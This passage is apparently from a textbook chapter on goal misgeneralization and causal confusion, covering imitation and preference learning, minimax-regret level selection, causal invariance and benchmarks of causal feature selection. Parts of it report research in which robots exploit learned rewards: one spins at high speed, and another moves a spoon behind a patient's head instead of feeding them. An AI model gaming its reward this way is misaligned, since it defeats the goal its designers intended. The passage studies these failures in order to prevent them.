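When two features always occur together in training, an agent may learn to pursue either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which. They trained agents in mazes to reach an object with a fixed shape and colour, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of these agents on a second object. They tested each of the 108 resulting agents on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

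The choices were coherent enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape tended to influence the choices more than colour. Values from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even for features that the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

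Brown and Young account for this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises its total value to a target T and divides the increase among its features. In the simplest version, each feature i has a salience s_i, and its value rises by

$$\Delta v_i=\frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}\,(T-v)$$

where v is the object's value before training and the sum runs over the object's features. Suppose shape is twice as salient as colour and T = 1. Training on a red diamond gives 0.8 to diamonds and 0.2 to red. A red cross then starts at 0.2, which leaves only 0.8 to divide, so crosses get 0.64 and red rises to 0.36. The agent now values diamonds more than crosses, although its latest training rewarded only crosses.

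A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the choices almost as well, so order mattered less in the data than in this example. The experiments used one type of network, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent. Langosco and colleagues got the opposite result for shape and colour. After learning to reach a yellow line, their agent chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A designer could use such a model to guess which correlate an agent will pursue, but probably only after fitting it to agents of the same kind.

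### Correlates in demonstrations

An agent can also learn by imitation, which means predicting what an expert would do in each situation and then doing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the danger with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that learns from video of the windscreen and the dashboard can predict braking from the light. If a stop lasts 50 frames, the light predicts braking correctly in 49 of them and misses only the frame in which the driver starts to brake. Once the network is driving, the light comes on only if the network brakes, so the network never starts to brake. A network trained without a view of the dashboard has to predict braking from a pedestrian in the road instead, and it drives well.

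The researchers call the pedestrian a cause of the expert's action and the light a nuisance variable. To test the idea, they took five standard control tasks, including the Atari game Pong, and gave the imitator an extra input that showed the previous action. In the games, this input was a small symbol on the screen. A control group of the same kind of network learned from the same demonstrations without the extra input. Both groups predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out data. In Pong, the networks with the extra input had lower prediction error but scored worse when they played. Across the tasks, the networks with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to catch up with the control group or never did.

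A test on held-out demonstrations cannot reveal the problem, because the correlate is just as reliable there as in training. De Haan and his co-authors found the same pattern in another group's results from a driving simulation. A network that was also given the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one without them (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with wide margins of error on both collision figures).

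To fix this, they search for the right graph by experiment. Each of the n input features may or may not cause the expert's action, so there are 2^n possible graphs. They train one network that takes a list of allowed features as an extra input, so it can act according to any of these graphs. Then they run the network with different lists and use linear regression to estimate how much each feature adds to the score. They could not use a standard algorithm to recover the graph from recorded data because it relies on faithfulness, which fails here.

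On the two simplest tasks, the method found the correct causes and came close to the control group's score after tens of episodes. In Pong, it kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the symbol. The method needs inputs that represent causes and nuisance variables separately. Results got worse on one task when a random rotation mixed both kinds of information in each input number. Asking the expert what to do in selected situations also worked on the simple tasks, but not on the Atari games.

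These tests were fairly artificial because, as *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out, the researchers had added the nuisance variable themselves. That paper deals with the common case in which the correlate is the agent's previous action, visible through a history of observations. Knowing the correlate in advance allows a simpler method that needs no access to the environment during training. Designers can usually choose the state in which a demonstration starts, and Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use this in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* to decide which features to hide from the imitator. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that influences the expert.

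### Correlates in preferences

A learned reward can go wrong in the same way. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of runs. They generated the comparisons from a known true reward, so they could check the outcome against it. The reward models predicted new comparisons well, but robots trained on them mostly failed:

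| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the failing robot scored 45.0 under the learned reward and the successful one scored 3.4, so poor optimization did not cause the failure. The failing robot folded its arm and spun very fast. High speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training runs, and by spinning the robot reached speeds far beyond any in those runs. When Tien and colleagues removed the features that did not affect the true reward, such as joint speeds, performance improved greatly.

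Removing features did not help with the feeding task, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth is an intended cause of the reward. In most training runs, the spoon approached from the front, so the reward model learned to use the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. Moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head therefore earned a higher score than feeding the patient. The arrow from spoon position to reward was correct, but the model had learned the wrong function for it. A designer who checked only which features the reward depends on would have found nothing wrong, but a few comparisons with the spoon behind the head would have shown the error.

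Omitting a cause from the reward model's inputs did even more damage. When the reward model for feeding could not observe the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. A robot with the same limited view succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward. The limited view was therefore enough for acting well but not for learning what the preferences were about.

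Choosing comparisons carefully can help separate a cause from its correlate. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid-world tasks, some of which have a misleading goal arrangement in 90% of the training environments. Their method picks the recorded run whose ranking would most reduce uncertainty about the reward, obtains its place in a complete ranking, and repeats. In a task where the goal was usually in one location during training, the average return rose from 3.5 to 7.2. In a task with doors it barely changed (1.6 against 1.7). These results come from only five runs per task, and the researchers call the statistical evidence not particularly strong. The method also chooses from a fixed set of recorded runs, so it cannot get rankings for situations outside that set.

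### Training where the goals conflict

A designer who controls the environment can create training situations that separate the cause from its correlate. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse which ways of choosing training levels rule out a proxy goal. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return for the true goal. In the coin game, levels with the coin at the end are non-distinguishing. Levels with a displaced coin are C-distinguishing for every C below 1, because an agent that runs to the end loses the whole reward.

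Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share in use. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and ordinary training optimizes the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Since no real training run finds the exact optimum, assume that training ends with some policy whose average return is within ε, the optimization error, of the best possible.

The theorem about ordinary training is that if α ≤ ε, training may end with a policy that, in use, is optimal for the proxy goal but falls more than βC short of the best return for the true goal. The proof takes a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere and, on distinguishing levels, does so in the way that is worst for the true goal. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the permitted error. In use, it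 loses more than C on a share β of the levels. For the coin game with α = ε = 0.01 and β = 0.9, this is the agent that earns 0.99 in training and 0.10 in use.

The theorem shows only that the bad policy is possible. How likely it is depends on the network and the training algorithm, which the theorem does not model. For the coin game, one can also calculate what happens above the threshold. If all of the permitted error falls on displaced coins, the agent may fail on a fraction ε/α of them, and its loss in use is at most 0.9 × ε/α (or 0.9, if α is smaller than ε). With ε = 0.01:

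| Displaced coins in training | Training reward for always running to the end | Largest loss in use that training permits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.018 |

The alternative that Abdel Sadek and colleagues study is based on regret, the expected return that a policy π loses on a level θ compared with the best policy for that level:

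$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

An adversary chooses the distribution of levels, Λ, to make the agent's average regret as large as possible, and the agent tries to keep this maximum small:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

They prove that any policy within ε of this minimax optimum is also within ε of the best return for the true goal in deployment, whatever the shares α and β. If the agent can observe the level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of it therefore has regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment. In the coin game, an agent that runs to the end has a regret of 1 on levels with displaced coins, so the adversary would choose only those levels. With ε = 0.01, the agent can miss at most 1% of displaced coins, whereas an agent trained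 ordinarily on levels of which 1% have displaced coins can miss all of them.

This works even if nobody knows the proxy goal, since the proof does not use it. Choosing training levels by regret also works better than choosing those with the lowest return. An adversary that minimizes return can choose impossible levels, where the agent learns nothing because every policy does equally badly. Regret on those levels is zero. The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot see everything that matters about the level, because even the best policy then has some regret.

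### Results in grid worlds

The theorem assumes a perfect adversary, and existing methods only approximate one. Abdel Sadek and his co-authors tested these methods in three mazes. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and in another it is usually on a dish. In the third, the agent earns rewards for opening chests with keys. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible, while the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison.

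Under ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the agent reliably pursued the true goal only when distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training levels in the corner and chest mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. The threshold varies considerably between tasks, so the 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun is not a general rule.

Prioritized level replay, a regret-based method, stores the levels on which the agent's estimated regret is highest and trains on those. ACCEL, another regret-based method, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the corner maze, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the true goal when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the total. With ACCEL, agents learned it in all three mazes at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, but only when the researchers supplied the exact best return for each level, which they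 calculated with a graph algorithm. Designers of more complex environments would seldom have that figure.

When the best possible return on a level is unknown, the regret-based methods estimate it as the highest return the agent has achieved there. This estimate worked badly in the keys and chests environment. An agent that spends its time collecting keys rarely gets a high return on a level with few chests, so its estimated regret there is low, and the adversary passes over the levels the agent most needs to train on. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Each regret-based method also failed when the share of levels that distinguish the cause from its correlate was too low. If that share is zero, replay cannot help, because it only repeats levels that have already come up.

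Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve as AI systems become more capable, since a stronger system also makes a stronger adversary. Their results generally support this, as the more advanced adversaries usually did better, but the chest maze shows that a flexible adversary with a biased estimate can do more harm than a simple one.

They state two assumptions: that training can reach distinguishing levels once someone or something has identified them, for instance in a simulator, and that the reward is correct in those levels. Regret-based training depends more heavily on the second assumption because it concentrates on rare situations, which the person who wrote the reward function is least likely to have thought about. If a bug in the game rewarded touching a wall in some unusual layout, the adversary would find that layout and train the agent to touch the wall.

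### Choosing interventions from the graph

The list of interventions that comes with an intended graph can also guide training. For each correlate in the graph, the designer looks for a change that makes it disagree with the intended cause. For CoinRun, including the correlates that Langosco and colleagues discovered, the list might be:

| Correlate of touching the coin | Intervention that separates them | What changes |
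|---|---|---|
| Reaching the end | Put the coin partway through the level | Starting state |
| Moving right | Mirror some levels, so that the coin is on the left | Starting state |
| Touching the end wall | Put the coin away from any wall | Starting state |
| Background colour | Repaint the background at random | Observation |
| Completing the level | Let a door end the level instead of the coin | Rules of the game |

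The last column follows *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which sorts shifts by the mechanism that changes. Its examples include starting the agent on a different side of a grid, shifting its field of view and making stationary obstacles move. It also has a category for changes to the reward, but a designer who wants to separate a cause from its correlates should keep the reward fixed, since changing it would change the goal.

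Moving coins does not address the correlate in the last row. An agent whose only goal is to complete levels has zero regret on levels with displaced coins, so even perfect minimax training on those levels would permit such an agent. Including the correlate in the graph helps designers remember to change the rules as well.

The interventions should also vary independently of one another. If every displaced coin came with a blue background, an agent could learn to look for the coin on blue backgrounds and run to the end on all others. Flipping the coin's location in about 9% of levels is enough to raise the share of displaced coins from 1% to 10%.

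A graph and a regret-based adversary are useful together, because the adversary can only select levels that the generator can produce. In the main experiments with ACCEL, the edits never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed such edits, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even though the original training distribution had no distinguishing levels. A designer with an intended graph knows which edits to allow, such as moving the cheese out of the corner, and can let the adversary control how often they are used.

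A designer may overlook a feature that the generator never varies. *Goal Misgeneralization* gives the example of an assistant that schedules a user's social life before a pandemic. It learns to book restaurants, but the user wanted to meet friends in whatever way suited them. Few people would have put "there is no pandemic" in a graph as something to vary. Inspecting the trained agent may help. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a case study in which the goal was always in the top right corner during training and the policy was a decision tree that a person can read. The researchers judged that the policy worked in that exact environment but had not generalized to the overall goal, so they built test environments with the goal in random places.

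All of this requires control over the training environment. For a reward model that scores text, a developer can get some of that control by editing answers one attribute at a time. But someone who works with hospital records or past driving data can only use the differences that already exist between the places and times the data come from.

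## When causal features carry over to a new environment

A developer who cannot rearrange the training environment can still decide which features a model may use. The usual advice from causal inference is to use the target's causes, because the process that produces the target tends to stay the same across environments, while features that merely accompany the target vary. The target might be a patient's diagnosis or the reward. If it is the reward, the predictor is a reward model, and its features should be the intended causes of reward.

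### The worst-case guarantee

Take a predictor that uses every direct cause of the target Y, uses nothing else, and has learned the right function of those causes. Suppose that the new environment differs from the old one only through interventions on the other variables, so the mechanism that sets Y is unchanged. Over all such interventions, however large, no other predictor has a smaller worst-case error. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, write this as

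$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell(Y,f_{\text{causal}}(X))]\le \min_f \sup_{Q}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Y,f(X))]$$

Here ℓ is a measure of error, such as the squared difference between prediction and target, and Q ranges over the distributions that interventions on the features can produce. The condition on Y matters because the causes keep their relation to Y only if nobody intervenes on Y itself, as *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) explains.

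An example with two features shows what the guarantee costs. X1 is a cause of Y, and X2 is an effect of Y:

$$X_1\sim N(0,1),\qquad Y=X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=Y+N_2$$

The noise terms N_Y and N_2 are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Given X1 alone, the best prediction of Y is X1, and the expected squared error is the variance of N_Y, which is 1. Given both features, the best prediction is their average, (X1 + X2)/2. Its error is (N_Y − N_2)/2, which has a variance of 0.5.

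Now suppose that X2 comes out k higher in the new environment, perhaps because a different laboratory measures it. The average moves by k/2, which adds k²/4 to the expected squared error. The causal predictor therefore wins only if 0.5 + k²/4 is greater than 1, which means that k must exceed √2, or about 1.41. X2 has a standard deviation of about 1.73 in training, so the shift has to be about 0.8 standard deviations. Other changes give other results:

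| Change in the new environment | Error using X1 | Error using X1 and X2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| X1 rises by k | 1 | 0.5 |
| X2 rises by k | 1 | 0.5 + k²/4 |
| Someone fixes X2 at a | 1 | 1.25 + a²/4 |
| Y's own mechanism adds k | 1 + k² | 0.5 + k²/4 |

The guarantee for this example also follows from the case in which someone fixes X2. X2 then carries no information about Y, so no predictor can get its error below 1. Every predictor's worst-case error is therefore at least 1, and the error of the causal predictor, which uses X1, never exceeds 1 unless Y's mechanism changes. If it does change, the causal predictor is worse for every k, because X2 rises with Y and X1 does not.

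In the coin game, predicting the reward from its cause alone loses no accuracy, because touching the coin (K) determines the reward. A correlate improves accuracy only when the observed causes leave part of the target unexplained.

The guarantee also requires the predictor to be right for values of the causes that never appeared in training. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes "causal support", meaning that the training environments together cover every value the causes can take. The feeding robot's reward model used the right cause, but its training had little coverage behind the patient's head.

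### Selection diagrams and transport

Whether a set of features carries over depends on which mechanisms change, and a designer can add that information to the graph. A selection diagram is a causal graph with a square node, S, that has an arrow into every variable whose mechanism differs between the two environments. A set of features is invariant if the distribution of Y given those features is the same in both. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) explains that a set is invariant if it d-separates S from Y, meaning it blocks every path between them. Including a variable blocks any path that runs through it, unless two of the path's arrows point into it. In that case, including the variable or one of its descendants opens the path.

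In the example, suppose S points to X2. Including X2 in the predictor opens the path S → X2 ← Y, so a predictor based on X1 alone is invariant but one based on both variables is not. If S points to X1 instead, X1 blocks the path S → X1 → Y, so both predictors are invariant. In the coin game, S points to the coin's location (L). K blocks the path S → L → K → R, so a reward model based on K carries over. Whether the agent reaches the end (E) does not block that path, so a reward model based on E fails when the coins move.

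The rule "use only the causes" is stricter than necessary for a designer who knows which mechanisms will change. Kostin and colleagues give the example of predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms in populations with different skin tones. One symptom's mechanism depends on skin tone, so the predictor should omit that symptom. If the other symptom's mechanism is the same in both populations, including it improves the prediction at no risk. In general, if there is no hidden confounding, the best invariant set leaves out only the effects of the target Y whose mechanisms change and everything downstream of them.

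Some quantities do change between environments but can still be calculated from the old data and a few facts about the new population. Pearl and Bareinboim developed the theory of such calculations, called transportability. In the basic case, the two populations differ only in the distribution of a variable Z that the treatment X does not affect. The effect of X in the new population is then

$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z)$$

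where P refers to the old population and P* to the new one. Suppose a trial finds that a drug cures 80% of mild cases and 40% of severe ones. If 75% of the trial's patients had mild cases, the overall cure rate was 70%. In a hospital where only 25% of cases are mild, the formula gives 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 50%. The hospital has to count its mild and severe cases, but it does not have to repeat the trial.

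Reweighting by severity works if S points only to severity. If the hospital's patients also respond differently to the drug, S points to the outcome as well, and the result is wrong. Every value of Z in the new population must also have occurred in the old one. A designer could use the same formula to predict how an agent will score when coins move, but only if the agent's record includes some levels with displaced coins.

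### Searching for invariance in data

When the causal graph is unknown, data from several environments can partly substitute for it. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, tests every subset of the features and keeps the subsets whose relation to Y is the same in every environment. It then outputs the features that all of those subsets share. If Y's mechanism is the same in every environment and certain other conditions hold, every feature in the output is a cause of Y.

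The output can be empty, though. Suppose the environments in the example differ only in the mean of X2. The subset containing only X1 passes the test, but so does the empty set, because the distribution of Y is the same in every environment. These two sets share no features, so the method returns no causes. Adding an environment with a different mean for X1 would change the mean of Y, which would rule out the empty set and leave X1 as the answer. Kostin and colleagues report that in practice the output is often empty or contains only a few of the causes. The number of subsets also doubles with each added feature, so the method soon becomes infeasible.

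Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is meant for inputs such as images, where the causes are not separate columns in a table. It learns a representation Φ of the input and a predictor w such that w is the best predictor from Φ in every training environment at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R^e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e$$

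R^e is the error in environment e. A related method, risk extrapolation (REx), penalizes differences in error between environments.

In 2020, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed that the IRM constraint can be too weak to exclude correlates. In their linear model, if there are no more training environments than dimensions of the correlates, a predictor based on correlates can satisfy the constraint and have a lower error than the best predictor that ignores them. With nonlinear models, a predictor can come very close to satisfying the constraint in training and still fail as badly as an ordinary one on data unlike the training data.

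A feature built from non-causal correlates can be invariant across two environments and still fail in a third. Suppose correlate A matches a yes-or-no label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, the rates are swapped for correlate B, and the two err independently. Neither correlate has an invariant relationship to the label, but the number of correlates that indicate "yes" does, because swapping A and B turns one environment into the other. A predictor that uses this number and guesses when A and B disagree is right 85% of the time in both environments, so it would beat a true cause that matches the label 75% of the time. If both correlations reversed in a third environment, the predictor would be right only 15% of the time.

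Experiments on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured images of handwritten digits, also show that the choice of training environments matters. Colour correlates positively with the label in some environments and negatively in others. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes environments with correlations of +90%, +80% and −90%. The baseline methods did well in the first two and badly in the third. Adding a training environment at +70% still left a large gap between performance in the worst environment and the typical one. Adding one at −80% nearly closed the gap, because the training data then included a reversed correlation.

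A developer can also look for correlates after training. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) measures how strongly a model's output depends on each feature in each environment. If only the correlates shift between environments, the model's dependence on causes stays constant while its dependence on correlates varies. If the causes shift too, which is common when the mix of patients changes, the test may label a cause as a correlate. The paper concludes that its test and IRM each detect correlates that the other misses, depending on the shift.

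### Nastl and Hardt's sixteen tasks

These methods have a poor record on real data. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared algorithms designed for new environments with ordinary training, which pools the data and minimizes the average error. On seven datasets, carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best of these algorithms. Nastl and Hardt asked the more basic question of whether a model does better in a new environment if it uses only causal features.

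The researchers used 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data divided into domains, such as racial groups in the diabetes task. After consulting published research and a medical practitioner, they sorted the features by their relation to the target. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The wider "arguably causal" set adds features that might be causes, including those that may also be effects. In the diabetes task, they classed education and past smoking as causal, but obesity and diet as only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change what people eat and how much they weigh. They classed high blood pressure as anti-causal, meaning an effect of the target.

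The causal sets were small compared with what was available:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, tuning them only on data from the original domain. In all 16 tasks, the models that used all features had the highest accuracy in both the original and the new domain, up to the margin of error. Models that used the "arguably causal" features came second, and models that used only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features often did little more than predict the more common answer.

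A less accurate model might still be more stable, so the researchers also measured how much accuracy dropped in the new domain. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features. The drop was smaller with causal features only in predicting hospital deaths, where the model simply predicted the more common answer. In 15 of the tasks, the drops with all features and with arguably causal features were indistinguishable.

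In all five tasks with features that the researchers classed as anti-causal (effects of the target), adding those features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain. Yet used alone, the anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant answer in the original domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one.

IRM, REx and three similar methods are designed to find causal structure, but none of them beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in the eight tasks that had enough training domains to test them. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of the six tasks where the researchers applied it. The PC algorithm, a standard method for recovering causal graphs, identified causes in four of 14. One cause it identified for unemployment was the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which the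 researchers regard as an effect.

The classification surely contains some mistakes, so Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison after removing one feature at a time from the causal sets and adding one at a time to the arguably causal sets. They also tested 500 random subsets of features per task. The only exceptions came from a task about whether students answer questions correctly, where some models did better without the feature that records which skill a question tests. That feature is almost certainly a cause, so the exceptions do not support selecting causal features.

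Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory". The theory's guarantee assumes that the features include all the direct causes and that the shifts may be arbitrarily large, and they think data like theirs are unlikely to meet its assumptions. They think it is up to advocates of causal methods to produce real datasets on which the methods succeed. They mention two candidates, predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting hospital deaths after a change of clinical information system.

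### Correlates as stand-ins for missing causes

Part of the explanation is probably that the data omit some causes. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, analyse a case in which Y is the sum of an observed cause, an unobserved cause and noise. Another feature, X, does not affect Y but partly reflects the unobserved cause. If the unobserved cause shifts, a predictor that includes X does better than one that uses only the observed cause, and its advantage grows with the shift. If X becomes noisier, the advantage shrinks until omitting X is better. When all variances are 1 in training, this happens once the variance of X's own noise has more than tripled.

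Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, also attribute Nastl and Hardt's results to hidden causes, specifically ones that affect both the features and the target. In a simulation, they gave each environment a different average level of a hidden cause. Y rose with X within each environment, but a regression on the pooled data showed Y falling as X rose. IRM and REx produced the same error. Giving the model summaries of each environment's data, such as the mean of X, corrected the direction of the relationship, and adding a feature that reflected the hidden cause improved the predictions further.

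Zuo and Wang's method decides for each new environment whether to keep such stand-ins, using only the distribution of the features there. It learns from the training environments which changes in that distribution indicate that a stand-in has become unreliable. On two years of hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, with each day as an environment, its average squared error was 33.8, compared with 35.1 for a regression on all the weather features. Invariant causal prediction found no invariant features, so it predicted a constant, with an error of 47.4. A model that adjusted every coefficient to the day did best, at 30.4. On census incomes, with states as environments, the main methods differed very little.

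More flexible adjustment can also produce large errors. In a version of the census test that used fixed summaries of each state, the model that adjusted every coefficient had an error of 24.1 in Alaska, compared with 0.78 for ordinary regression. Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states' summaries.

Choosing from the features alone also has a limit that more data cannot remove. Extra variation in the unobserved cause makes X more useful and extra noise in X makes it less useful, but both can produce the same distribution of observed features. A rule based only on the features cannot choose correctly in both cases, so the choice requires knowing which mechanism changed.

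### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

Another explanation is that the usual tests are too easy. Across many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the original environment are also more accurate in the new one, a pattern called accuracy on the line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this pattern reveals a defect in the benchmarks rather than showing that correlates do little harm, because it disappears when a shift makes relying on correlates harmful. They audited leading datasets and found that most show the pattern. In the example with X1 and X2, a benchmark in which k never exceeded 1.41 would rank the two predictors the same way in every environment, hiding the risk of using X2.

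*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a Stanford HAI article, describes a model that was trained to find collapsed lungs in medical images but used chest tubes as a cue. Doctors insert these tubes after diagnosis, so the model could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis. A test set with tubes in the usual places would not reveal this problem.

Averages can hide such failures too. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found groups of similar examples in standard test sets on which the pattern reverses, some making up more than half of the test set. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the pattern.

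This reply weakens the case for inferring safety from benchmark results, but it does not show how often harmful shifts happen in practice. The audit Stanford HAI describes covered image datasets and a collection of online comments, not Nastl and Hardt's tabular datasets. For shifts like those between American states, the evidence still favours using all the features.

Tests from 2026 fit the same account. In a simulation in *PRISM* (2026), a paper on privacy-protected training data, the effects of the target stopped being informative at test time. Models that used only the causes scored about 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while models that used the strongest correlates scored about 0.49. Keeping the correlates helped in another simulation, where they stayed informative. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reversed the sign of a correlate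 and found that the error of a model with all features rose about 18-fold, however much training data it had. The researchers in both cases chose a shift that breaks the correlate, so these results illustrate the theory but give little evidence of how common such shifts are.

The 2026 results on real data come from methods that favour stable or causal features without excluding all others. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph to guide the construction of new features from census data. Its models kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a method guided by correlations did worse than using the unprocessed features. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) searches for features that give a low average error and similar errors across environments, and reports better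 predictions in new environments than competing methods. Both results are compatible with Nastl and Hardt's, because using causal structure as a guide does not require discarding every non-causal feature.

Kostin and colleagues consider a developer who has a few labelled examples from the new environment and several candidate sets of features. They prove that the developer can use the examples to identify the best set only if its error is sufficiently lower than that of the others, and that the number of examples needed is roughly inversely proportional to this difference in error. In the example above, the difference is zero at k = 1.41, where the choice of set does not matter, and 3.5 at k = 4. In the linear models they study, large shifts produce large differences, so causal knowledge helps most when the shift is large.

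A reward model is likely to face larger shifts than a census predictor. People in Texas have much the same combinations of age, education and income as people in California. But training an agent against a reward model pushes the agent towards whatever raises the score, as happened with the spinning robot in Tien and colleagues' reaching task. The resulting shift is much closer to the arbitrary interventions that the guarantee covers. Nastl and Hardt's results are therefore only weak evidence that a reward model can safely rely on correlates.

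### Shifts outside the graph

The guarantee covers interventions on the features of a fixed graph, but not changes in a variable that the graph omits because it never varied in training. Suppose Y is X1 + W plus noise, but W was zero throughout training. A graph without W describes the training data accurately. If W becomes k after deployment, the errors are the same as if Y's mechanism had changed to add k, and the designer cannot write do(W = k) because W is not in the graph.

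A new variable requires the designer to add a node to the intended graph and decide which arrows it needs. In the pandemic that upset the scheduling assistant's plans, for example, the designer would add a node for infection risk with an arrow into the utility, and keep the existing arrows, including the one from meeting friends to the utility. But the old training data contain no evidence about how much infection risk should count.

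Selection affects which cases get into the data. In the example, suppose only cases with Y above zero are recorded. Among recorded cases with X1 = 0, the average of Y is about 0.8, although it is 0 among all cases with X1 = 0. A predictor trained on these records will be wrong when applied to the whole population, even if it uses only the cause. If inclusion depended only on X1, the relation between X1 and Y would be the same in the records as in the population.

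Selection can also create a correlation or reverse its sign. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) built different environments by choosing cases according to how a spurious feature related to the output. As the output rose, the feature rose in one training environment and fell in another. One of the biased sets looked similar to a representative one on a standard summary of the inputs, so a developer could easily overlook the bias.

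Selection does not change the intended graph, because it does not change what the designer cares about. But the data-generating graph needs an extra node for whether a case is included in the data, with arrows from everything that affects inclusion. For example, if users rate a chatbot's responses only when they are delighted or annoyed, the graph needs an arrow from the rating to inclusion. The developer then has to correct for the missing ratings or collect ratings from a random sample of conversations.

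The target's own mechanism can change between environments even when every variable is recorded. Reddy and colleagues give the example of predicting who receives food stamps, where eligibility rules differ between American states. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. In a selection diagram, the selection node S then points directly to the target Y, and no set of features can block that arrow.

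Whether the designer should change the intended graph depends on whose standard has changed. If the designer wants something different in each state, the designer has to give the utility a different table for each state or make the local rule one of the utility's parents. If instead a new group of raters has started to reward longer answers, the intended graph should stay as it is, and the developer should correct the labels. The records can look the same in both cases, because the same features now go with different labels.

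## Building reward models from a causal graph

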